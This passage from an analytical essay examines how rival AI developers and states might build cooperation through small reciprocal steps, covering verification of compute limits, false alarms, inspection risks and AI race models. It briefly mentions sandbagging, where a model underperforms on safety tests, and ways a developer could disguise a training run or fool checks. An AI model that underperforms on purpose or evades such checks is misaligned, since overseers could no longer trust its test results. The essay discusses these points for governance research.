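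Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli reached the opposite result a year later in *"Raise the stakes" evolves into a defector*. They let the opening investment and the size of each increase change through small mutations. Over many generations, the players invested less and less until they barely cooperated.

The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how players can vary. If strategies come from a fixed list, the rule has to withstand only the kinds of cheating on that list, but if behaviour can vary by any amount, the rule also has to withstand partners that are just slightly less generous.

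A simplified example shows how fragile the rule can be. Suppose each of two partners adds 2 to their last investment if the other matched or beat it, and otherwise drops to the amount the other gave. If both open with 10, they go on to 12, 14 and 16. If one opens with 9 instead, that partner rises to 11 in the next round while the other drops to 9. They then swap amounts every round, so the stakes never get past 11, although neither partner set out to cheat.

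The Beijing game avoided this difficulty because players had to give either the exact amount or nothing, so nobody could give slightly less. Developers could copy this by agreeing in advance on what each step requires, instead of each trying to match what the other seems to have done.

### GRIT in the laboratory

Under Osgood's GRIT, one side makes the first concession without waiting for an agreement. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested parts of the plan with students playing conflict games, usually against a scripted, simulated opponent.

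Lindskold and Michael Collins (1978) found that both individuals and small groups cooperated more with an opponent that followed GRIT than with one that played tit-for-tat. Other experiments in the series tested parts of GRIT and found that announcing a cooperative intention in advance increased cooperation and that repeated conciliatory acts built trust. Conciliation also worked better when the side offering it was as strong as its opponent and so harder to exploit.

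These tests show how people respond to a side that really is following GRIT, because that side was scripted to follow it. They can't show whether a distrustful rival would be willing to make the opening concession, or whether a dishonest one could use the same announcements to make its opponent feel safe when it isn't. The students who received friendly messages had also been in conflict with the sender for only a few rounds of a game.

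### When one side starts ahead

The finding about equal strength matters because AI developers are rarely equally strong. In *When Goliath Shares with David*, Ganglmair and Holcomb (2026) studied competitors who can exchange ideas but start with different numbers of them. The one with more ideas decides whether to share its initial stock. If it does, the two take turns. On each turn, a player may find a new idea and, if it does, decides whether to share it. The exchange ends when a player fails to find an idea or keeps one to itself. Players earn more for having more ideas and for having more than their competitor.

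In their model, a large head start makes it harder to begin an exchange but not to continue one. Suppose each idea cuts a firm's production costs by 10%, each side has a 90% chance of finding a new idea on its turn, and half of a firm's payoff depends on its lead. By their formula, a leader that fully expects its competitor to reciprocate gains by sharing a head start of up to three ideas, but not four. Once it has shared them, both sides do better to keep sharing.

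The laboratory results followed this pattern. When the gap was below the model's threshold, it had little effect on whether leaders shared. Above the threshold, 64.4% of leaders began an exchange, compared with 94.7% in the comparison group. Players who were generally reluctant to share accounted for the drop. Only 37% of them began an exchange when the gap was largest, while about 90% or more of the most willing sharers did so whatever the size of the gap.

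Once an exchange had begun, the initial gap didn't predict who would later withhold an idea. A player's expectations about what the other would do were a much better predictor. Ganglmair and Holcomb conclude that unequal partners need help with the first move, perhaps through a pilot project or by disclosing information in phases, but don't need special support to continue.

That conclusion may be too optimistic for AI developers. In the model, a leader that shares its initial stock gives up its head start, so the two sides are roughly level for the rest of the exchange. But a leading developer that agreed to a two-week delay would still be ahead when the delay ended. The experiment doesn't show whether cooperation would last as well if the gap remained. It also didn't test phased disclosure, which would let the leader risk one idea at a time but would keep it ahead for longer.

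### What carries over to firms and states

The small stakes in these experiments could make cooperation look easier than it would be for real rivals. In Beijing, a player who gave 14 points and got nothing back lost about five US cents. In Wisconsin, students whose points were worth six cents behaved no differently from those whose points were worth two, but none of them left with more than $24. A student who cooperates out of decency gives up pocket money, but a chief executive might lose a market, and a government might fear for its security.

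The students also found out after every round whether cooperation had failed, whereas a developer might not learn for months that its rival had broken a pledge. In the meantime, it would keep making larger commitments based on a false record.

These experiments also can't show what people would do if cheating once could put them permanently ahead, because none of the players could win outright. A student in Wisconsin who cheated her partner gained at most 10 points and had a new partner a few minutes later. Even in the game about sharing ideas, a player who withheld one gained only a limited advantage.

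Other features of the experiments probably made cooperation harder. The students in Wisconsin and Beijing were anonymous and couldn't talk, and each pair in Wisconsin had only two steps. Rival developers can negotiate, put their terms in writing and deal with each other for years. If they have a way to check who has broken an agreement, they can also respond to that company alone. In Beijing, a player let down by one partner could only stop giving, which also punished the two who had cooperated.

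The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a pact between AI companies would hold, but the contrast between the games is more useful. If developers mainly fear being the only one to slow down, the Beijing results are encouraging, provided that commitments grow gradually and everyone can see that earlier ones were kept. If each developer would rather race while the others hold back, the Wisconsin game is the closer match. In that game, both players cooperated at the last step in about one in ten of the pairs that had cooperated at the first.

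## How can a rival check that a commitment was kept?

The students in Wisconsin and Beijing saw the result of every round, but rival AI developers and governments need verification, a way for each side to find out whether the other kept its commitment. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, verification would ideally keep both sides' most important secrets safe.

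### What makes a step checkable

Suppose two developers promise to postpone their next large training run by two weeks. They first have to define a training run, since a developer could otherwise spend the two weeks improving an old model instead of starting a new one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers both cases in a draft treaty for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. The treaty, which no government has adopted, would ban using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a new model, or more than another 10²³ to train an existing one. These limits would be easier to apply than a ban on training "dangerous" models, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

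The act also has to leave a trace that outsiders can see. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A better training method that a few researchers work out on a whiteboard leaves almost no trace.

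Both sides need to know how long cheating could go unnoticed. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a developer that cheats for *k* steps before its rival notices gains 2 per step, then loses 2 in every later step under permanent retaliation. Cheating brings no net gain if the discount factor, raised to the power *k*, is at least ½. At a discount factor of 0.9, the rival can take up to six steps to notice, or 12 weeks if each step lasts two weeks. A quarterly report would be right at the limit. The draft treaty would have governments update their registers of large chip clusters every 90 days, though it would also put inspectors on site.

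Finally, somebody has to decide whether a suspicious trace amounts to a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes the technical means of checking an agreement from the institution that settles disputes about it, and better sensors can't make up for a weak institution. In the draft treaty, a council would judge violations and approve surprise inspections. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself or a ruling against it. The accuser would still have its own spies and satellites, but it wouldn't have a ruling that other countries had agreed to respect.

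### Five possible first steps

AI developers could start with several kinds of commitment, which differ in how much they reveal and how easy they are to fake.

| First step | What a rival learns | Main cost to an honest developer | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of serious incidents | That something went wrong | Embarrassment and legal risk | Say nothing |
| Published safety test results | How a model did on certain tests | Clues to the model's strengths | Pick easy tests or leave out a model |
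| Outside evaluators | Whether the company's account matches its records | Exposure of trade secrets | Keep a project out of their sight |
| Reports on large computing clusters | Where the chips are and how many there are | Clues to strategy, and a list of targets | Leave out a cluster |
| Limits on training runs | Whether the developer is holding back | Delay and intrusive monitoring | Disguise the run or do it elsewhere |

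Incident notices and published test results need no new technology, but they give little evidence of whether a developer has slowed down. If no notice appears, either nothing went wrong or the company didn't report it. A rival can repeat a published test on a model that is on sale, but not on one kept in-house. Even an honest company can publish misleading results if its model does worse on a test than it could, which is known as sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists sandbagging among the open problems in testing models.

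Outside evaluators can learn more, especially if they work inside the company with access to its models, records and staff. AI companies have begun to promise such access. An embedded evaluator could check whether a postponed run had stopped and tell the rival only yes or no. The rival would have to trust that the evaluator was competent, independent and able to see every project that mattered.

Outsiders can check a report on large clusters against satellite images, electricity use and chip sales. A small cluster is easier to leave out, and it may be enough to break a limit on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach their limit of 10²⁴ calculations. On the same assumptions, 1,000 would take about 12 days. But the limit is deliberately low, slightly below what developers used for near-frontier models in 2025, so a run of that size wouldn't necessarily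 put a cheat ahead.

Limits on training come closest to the restraint that rivals want from each other, but they are the hardest to check because a developer has to show that something didn't happen. The simplest way would be to switch off a known cluster, which a power meter could confirm while revealing almost nothing about the developer's research. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $3.1 billion. If the chips last four years, leaving them idle for two weeks wastes about $30 million of that, plus any income they would have earned. But the meter can't show whether the developer moved its training run to another site.

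### What exists and what is still a proposal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into confirming that declared chips did what their owner said and confirming that the owner has no undeclared chips doing something else. The paper describes six largely independent methods for checking agreements that cover thousands of chips running for months.

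Three of the methods rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these fairly quickly, but these methods may not work well against a state that trusts only loyal employees with a secret project and coaches them for interviews.

The other three rely on devices. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do, and taps on the cables between chips could copy the data passing through. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use, so that an assessor could check whether the declared work accounted for all of that power.

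An assessor could also rerun a random sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Suppose a developer disguised a banned run as 200 ordinary jobs. If the assessor reran 1% of all jobs, there would be an 87% chance of catching at least one of the disguised ones in the sample. However, a developer might design code and data to fool the rerun, and researchers still have to develop tests to detect this, according to Baker and colleagues. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could get around the device-based methods until research on those methods makes substantial progress.

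*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This would provide raw evidence of how declared chips were used, but it wouldn't reveal undeclared ones. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some aren't ready to use, and Scher warns that others may prove undesirable.

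Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues think their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how much intrusion states would accept. The draft treaty would station inspectors in data centres and switch off any chips they couldn't check, while Harack and colleagues assume that states will use AI for sensitive military and intelligence work and will want to protect it.

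Two developers that want to begin now therefore have to rely mostly on people to verify commitments. They could admit evaluators, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders watch their largest data centres while engineers develop better verification devices.

### What false alarms do to a scheme

Checks can also raise false alarms. On a power meter, an ordinary surge in customer demand could look like a hidden training run. If each honest step has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of completing 20 steps without one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A scheme that ends at the first alarm therefore has a 64% chance of ending within 20 steps even if nobody cheats.

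Most alarms may be false even when some cheating occurs. Suppose a rival cheats in 50 out of 1,000 steps, and the check catches 80% of the cheating but also flags 5% of honest steps. The check would raise 40 real alarms and, from the 950 honest steps, about 48 false ones.

The two sides could tolerate a few alarms. If the scheme ended only at the fourth alarm, the chance of its ending within 20 honest steps would fall from 64% to under 2%. But a cheat could then violate the commitment up to three times without ending the scheme. If the stakes were rising, the cheat would save those violations for the largest steps.

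Forgiving at random is harder to exploit because a cheat doesn't know when it will be forgiven. With the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, a developer that cheats once against tit-for-tat gains 2 and then loses 2.7. If its rival forgives a quarter of apparent violations, the expected loss falls to just over 2, which is still enough to deter cheating if the check always catches it. Forgiveness also breaks the cycle of mutual punishment that a false alarm can start.

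In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a different remedy, temporary punishment of a fixed length. In their model, the members of a cartel agree to restrict production but can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price can fall because someone cheated or because demand was weak. Whenever the price falls far enough, they all compete for a fixed period and then go back to restricting production. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so the members know that weak demand caused the low price. They still have to carry out the punishment, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

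Two developers could likewise race for a fixed number of steps after an alarm and then return to restraint. The table uses the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a discount factor of 0.9, and a check that catches 80% of cheating and raises a false alarm in 5% of honest steps.

| How long both race after an alarm | Share of the gains from cooperation that they keep | Largest one-step gain from cheating that this deters |
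|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 92% | 2.4 |
| 5 steps | 84% | 4.7 |
| Forever | 69% | 9.3 |

Cheating gains a developer 2 in this game, so two steps of racing are enough to deter it and waste much less than permanent retaliation. But a developer knows this punishment will end, so if one step offered a gain of 3, it would cheat, accept two steps of racing, and then expect its rival to cooperate again. The punishment therefore has to be long enough to deter cheating at the most tempting step. The calculation also assumes that two steps of racing leave both sides as they were before, which may not be true if one of them trains a much better model in that time.

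The rivals could also ask questions before retaliating. Under the draft treaty, a government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the council could order an inspection, and the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it.

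Suppose such an inquiry clears nine out of ten false alarms but also wrongly clears one in ten real cheats. The chance that a false alarm ends the scheme within 20 honest steps falls from 64% to about 10%, while the chance of catching a cheat falls only from 80% to 72%. A quick and accurate inquiry therefore weakens deterrence only slightly. It mainly helps a cheat by giving it time. The explanation and the wait for inspectors could take six days even if the council decided immediately, which is long enough for 1,000 hidden chips to complete half of the 12-day run described above.

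### When inspection reveals too much

An inquiry works only if the accused side lets inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating may also see how to defeat it. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating can't explain on its own why such agreements are rare, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look anywhere.

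In one model, one state can arm in secret and the other can respond with an arms race or a war. A deal has to reveal enough about the first state to deter it from cheating, but not so much that the second would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose inspectors had to visit 60% of a country's military sites to deter cheating, but a rival that had seen more than 40% would know enough to attack. No level of inspection would then be acceptable to both sides.

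In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides would always reach a deal if inspection revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors could then see everything, so the other side could respond to cheating as quickly as it would have without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of the main model, but note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain because a state that complied might still be punished.

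The access that inspectors need to verify a commitment can also threaten the security of the party being inspected. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was still hiding weapons. An AI developer that was keeping its commitment but turned away an evaluator could be misjudged in the same way.

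Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They never agreed to limit aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so a limit would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspections would reveal how poorly prepared it was for war.

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. American negotiators had proposed inspections at any time and any place, but then decided that the United States couldn't accept such inspections either. They later developed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

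The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. We can't tell from this figure how much of that arming better inspections would have prevented, because the rivals also had other reasons to arm.

### Is AI easier to check than weapons?

Like battleships, the largest AI data centres are big, expensive and hard to hide. Their chips also come from very few suppliers. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Counting chips therefore looks easier than counting many kinds of weapon.

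Checking what the chips are doing is more like the aircraft problem. The same hardware can answer customers' questions, design a drug or train a more dangerous model, and these uses may look alike from outside. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for arms control, since states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. An inspector who looks inside the data centre to tell the uses apart may also see the developer's models, code and data, and anyone who copies a model's files has the model.

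Computers may also help, because they can process a secret without showing it to anyone. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. Each side would send it confidential records, and the machines would release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit. This would do the same job as the missile sensor. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could let states and companies make credible commitments without exposing their secrets. Nobody has yet built and tested a full system of this kind, and each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the hardware.

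Two companies probably face a milder version of the trade-off than two states do. If an evaluator leaks a company's methods, the company may lose a market, but the leak won't help anyone attack it militarily. The company can also sue. Governments would have no court to turn to, and each would worry that the other had planted spies among the inspectors, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq.

AI is also a harder case because the same check becomes weaker every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 120 in four years. Intelligence agencies can probably find the larger cluster but might well miss the smaller one. This is why the draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods as well as large training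 runs, even though research is much harder to monitor.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to pause and finds a similar problem. The pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. As computing power grows, a country that cheats in secret can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In Gan's calibration, the agreement can last until about month 25 if both countries do matching, verified safety research, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32.

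## What if a small lead can decide the race?

A developer that catches its rival cheating can respond only if the race is still undecided. The small-step schemes described so far assume that a cheater gains only what was at stake in that step. This may not be true of AI, because a developer that secretly trained through a two-week pause might gain a lead that nobody could close.

### A prize that doesn't shrink with the step

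Suppose two developers each earn 5 per step by cooperating, with a discount factor of 0.9. Cooperating forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50. Cheating earns 10 once and ends the scheme, so neither has a reason to cheat. But if cheating also brings a chance *h* of a decisive lead worth 1,000, it is worth 10 + 1,000*h*, which is more than 50 when *h* is above 4%.

Cutting each step into ten shorter ones doesn't help if *h* stays the same. Cooperation then earns 0.5 per step and is worth about 48 in total, while cheating earns 1 plus the same chance at 1,000. Cheating becomes the better choice once *h* passes 4.7%, which is barely higher than before.

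Short steps do help if they also reduce *h*, the chance that cheating brings a decisive lead. Suppose *h* is 8% when a developer cheats for a full step. If cheating for a tenth as long reduces *h* to 0.8%, cheating is worth only 9, and both developers cooperate. If *h* is still 8% after even a brief head start, cheating is worth 81, and they cheat. As before, the rival also has to notice the cheating quickly.

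Patience does less to sustain cooperation here than in the ordinary repeated game. At a discount factor of 0.99, cooperation is worth 500, so if the value of the lead stayed at 1,000, *h* could reach 49% before cheating became the better choice. But a developer that cares more about the future also values a lasting lead more. If the lead brings 100 per step forever, it is worth 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99, and the limit on *h* rises only from 4% to 4.9%. The limit stays below 5% however patient the developer is, because cooperation brings a twentieth as much per step as the lead.

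The honest developer also risks more than it seems. If losing the race would mean a loss of 1,000, a 4% chance of losing adds an expected loss of 40 to the 10 it thought it was risking.

### Bargains that change the balance of power

States have a similar problem when they bargain over territory, because the side that gains land can use it to demand more. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide territory over many periods. In each period, one state announces a division and the other either accepts it or goes to war. War is destructive and eliminates the loser. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period.

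The states in this model don't go to war if neither likes gambling, they can divide the territory as finely as they want, and a small gain in land always brings only a small gain in strength. One state may still take the other's land in pieces too small to be worth fighting over. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, the discount factor is 0.9, and a war would cost the threatened state as much as all the territory is worth in one period. By Fearon's formula, the threatened state gives up 1% of the territory per period. It would lose everything in about 50 periods if the land were split equally at the start.

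If extra land adds little to a state's odds of winning a war, the slicing stops, and most starting divisions of the land lead to a stable balance. If extra land adds a lot, the side that starts out weaker ends up with little or nothing.

A sudden jump in strength can cause a war. Suppose each state holds half the land, but the stronger one would win a war 65% of the time. With the same discount factor and a war equally costly to both, the weaker state has these options:

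| What the weaker state does | Its payoff, as a share of the value of holding everything forever |
|---|---|
| Fights now | 25% |
| Gives up a sliver of land that leaves the odds unchanged | 27.5% |
| Gives up a sliver that raises its rival's chance of winning to 90% | 5% |

A state will give up an ordinary sliver of territory, but it will fight over one that greatly changes the odds in a war, such as the riverbank that protects its capital. Both states would be better off if the stronger one could credibly promise not to exploit its new position, but it can't, because it would gain by breaking the promise.

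The chance *h* works much like the odds of victory in Fearon's model. If power grows smoothly with AI capability, two developers can make their steps small enough that cheating on one hardly matters. But power may jump at a threshold, such as the point at which an AI system can do most of the work of designing its successor. Close to that threshold, no step is small enough to be safe, and a developer that expects its rival to cross first has a reason to abandon the scheme beforehand.

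A leader could try to pay a laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, explain why this may fail. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it no longer needs to pay, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree. Paying everything at the start doesn't work either, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

One proposal is for the leader to share some of its discoveries while the laggard does no research of its own. The leader keeps its lead, but the laggard stays close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. In one example where the stakes of winning are high, this works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather let it race.

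### How a lead affects safety

A developer that fears losing a narrow lead may also take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

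A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's system works. Here *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how safe it can be. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4, because the second team has less to gain by reducing its own safety.

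The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Chance of disaster if each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

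Less enmity makes every one of these races safer, but knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. An evaluator checking a pause therefore has another reason to tell the rival only whether the pause held, not how capable the paused model is.

The danger of openness depends on how much a small lead matters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large advantage. Two states that see each other's capabilities may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or sharply cut safety to win if they learn that they are close. On balance, seeing both sides' capabilities is safer than seeing only one's own, except when small leads are highly decisive.

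Racers may also be able to wait until they understand a technology better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that move through three levels of knowledge at unpredictable times. In each period, a state can wait, deploy its most capable technology, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, the technology is safe and always works. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

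In this model, a laggard waits if it doesn't much mind losing or if its technology is too weak to give it a real chance. It gambles if it badly wants to avoid losing and its technology is good enough. In that case, letting the laggard catch up can reduce the risk, because it can then get the same performance from a version of the technology that it understands better. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader is in the most danger when its rival is close, partly because teams choose only once and can't wait for safer technology.

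Making a technology safer can also increase the overall risk. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most capable technology if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, both waiting is an equilibrium. A safety advance that cut that chance from 21% to 16% could lead both to deploy, though further advances would eventually make the race safer again. Reducing enmity has no such drawback in this model, so a trust-building scheme that made the two sides less afraid of losing to each other could reduce the overall risk even if it never slowed anyone down.

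### When promises can be punished

Rivals could also promise to race safely and punish those who break the promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers that race either safely or unsafely throughout. Safe development is slower and costs more. The first to finish wins a large prize, and the two share it if they finish together. An unsafe developer may lose all its winnings in a disaster.

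In their main example, an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Leaving aside small payments along the way, the prize is worth these amounts per step, where *r* is the chance of disaster:

| The two developers | Safe developer gets | Unsafe developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 | – |
| One safe, one unsafe | 0 | 150 × (1 − *r*) |
| Both unsafe | – | 75 × (1 − *r*) |

If the chance of disaster is below 33%, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, so neither wants a pact. Between 33% and 67%, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and above 67%, they face a stag hunt. In Han and colleagues' simulations, where developers tend to copy whoever has done best, unsafe racing still spreads until the chance of disaster passes about 78%. Between 67% and 78%, a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival does better by being unsafe.

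In an extension of the model, the two developers can promise to be safe before they race. The promise works as an assurance contract, and a developer that refuses to make it can race unsafely without penalty. If a developer makes the promise and then breaks it, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, but a partner that does this also slows itself down.

Voluntary promises of this kind work well in the simulations. When the risk is low, most developers openly refuse to promise safety, and they race. In the lower part of the range of risk where unsafe racing is tempting but harmful, most promise to be safe, keep their word and punish cheats. At higher risks, most are safe even without a promise. But if punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers still make promises and break them.

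But the punishment is unusually quick and strong. It can follow a single unsafe round, and in the main example it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer. When an outside institution cuts the cheat's speed only to 1, the promises prevent less unsafe racing.

Two developers that agree to pause training usually have a much weaker punishment than the one in the model. If one cheats, the other can resume its own training, but this doesn't slow the cheater down. A government or chip supplier would come closer to the model's punishment if it cut off the cheater's computing power before the cheater won.

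### How much is a lead worth?

The first example assumed that the winner would benefit from winning, but rushing to win could end in disaster. In a 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that developers have more reason to cooperate when a failure would hurt all of them and when getting ahead brings little advantage. Developers may then face a stag hunt, as the LessWrong post on the AI race also argued.

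Suppose cheating brings a 10% chance of winning the prize of 1,000, but winning this way may cause a disaster that leaves the winner with a loss of 9,000 instead of the prize. If the chance of disaster after winning is *d*, cheating is worth 110 − 1,000*d*, which is less than the 50 from cooperating once *d* passes 6%. If the disaster would bring a loss of only 1,000, *d* would have to pass 30%.

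This deterrent may weaken during a successful pause, because safety research makes winning less dangerous. If the chance of disaster falls from 8% to 4%, the value of cheating rises from 30 to 70, which gives a previously cooperative developer a reason to cheat. So the two developers would need better checks or stronger penalties as their safety research succeeded.

Leads might also be temporary. If a lead brings 100 per step for as long as it lasts, its length makes a large difference to how much temptation the scheme can withstand:

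| How long the lead lasts | Value of the lead | Cheating pays if the chance of getting it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100 | 40% |
| 3 steps | 271 | 15% |
| 6 steps | 469 | 9% |
| 12 steps | 718 | 6% |
| Forever | 1,000 | 4% |

Leads may be short. The commenter on the proposed researchers' walkout thought less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leaders. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a company one year behind could match the leader's current model with a third of the computing power the leader used. Stafford and Trager note that AI innovations have spread quickly across borders, although governments can slow this by restricting exports and research exchanges.

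A short lead could still be decisive if AI systems greatly speed up AI research. Suppose a follower reaches every milestone three months after the leader, and some measure of capability doubles every four months. The leader's systems are about 68% more capable than the follower's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the leader's systems are eight times as capable, although the follower is still only three months behind. Two weeks of secret training would put a developer about 8% ahead at the slower pace and 38% at the faster one.

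Whether the leader could make this advantage permanent depends on what it could do in those three months. For example, it might break into the follower's systems or persuade a government to cut off the follower's chips. If it could do neither, the follower would soon have the same capabilities, though by then the leader would have moved further ahead.

### More than two rivals

When there are many rivals, a developer can free-ride on a pact by refusing to join. Suppose there are ten developers. Each one that slows down loses 20 but makes the race safer, which is worth 5 to every developer, including itself. A developer that slows down alone loses 15. If four slow down, they break even. If five slow down, they gain 5 each, while the other five gain 25 each without giving anything up.

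If the pact ends whenever membership falls below five, none of its five members wants to leave, since each would lose its gain of 5. But the other five developers have no reason to join. If all ten joined, each would gain 30, but a member that left would get 45 if the other nine stayed. The self-enforcing pact of five produces a total gain of 150 across all ten developers, half the 300 they would gain if they all joined.

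This assumes that every developer's restraint is equally useful. If a small lead can decide the race, the most capable outsider matters far more than the rest. In the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, suppose the top teams form a pact and act as one, so they have to stay ahead only of the best team outside it. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities that everyone knows, their formula for the leader's safety gives these results:

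| Teams in the pact | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| Top two | 67% |
| Top three | 50% |
| Top four | 33% |
| All five | 0% |

If the second-best team refuses to join, the chance of disaster stays at 83% even if the other four form a pact, because the leader still has to stay ahead of the same rival. But a pact between only the top two teams doubles the chance that the leader's system works, from 17% to 33%. The leader could therefore give the second team up to half the prize without being worse off.

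The members' lead also limits how long they can pause. If the closest outsider is two months behind and keeps working, the members can stop for about two months and could use that time for safety research. A longer pause would give the outsider the lead.

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If capabilities range from 0 to 6 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

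In Han and colleagues' model, by contrast, the range of risks at which developers choose safety without any pressure shrinks towards zero as more of them join the race. More safe developers have to share the prize, while a single unsafe one can still take all of it. If the unsafe developer is again 1.5 times as fast, it gains by abandoning safety unless the chance of disaster is above 67% with two racers, 87% with five or 93% with ten.

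More rivals also make it harder to retaliate against an outsider. In Han and colleagues' simulations, developers meet in pairs, so they can be safe with a partner that promises safety and race against one that refuses. In a single race with many competitors, racing against an outsider also hurts the members that kept their promises, as retaliation did in the Beijing experiment.

The members therefore need penalties or rewards that apply only to the outsider. As Stafford and Trager propose, they could offer the outsider some of their technology in return for staying out of the race, if it is neither too close behind them nor too far.

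## Have small reciprocal steps worked between rival states?

Two superpowers can't easily bribe each other to cooperate, and trying to punish each other may start a war. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, designed GRIT so that one of them could begin it alone. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he argued that the arms race kept escalating because each side armed out of fear and the other took this as proof of hostility. A government that made a series of small concessions might start the same process in reverse.

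### Osgood's rules

A government following GRIT would:

- announce each step beforehand, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension
- carry it out on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything in return
- invite the rival to respond, but let it choose how
- make the step as clear and as easy to check as possible
- keep enough nuclear and conventional forces to deter an attack throughout
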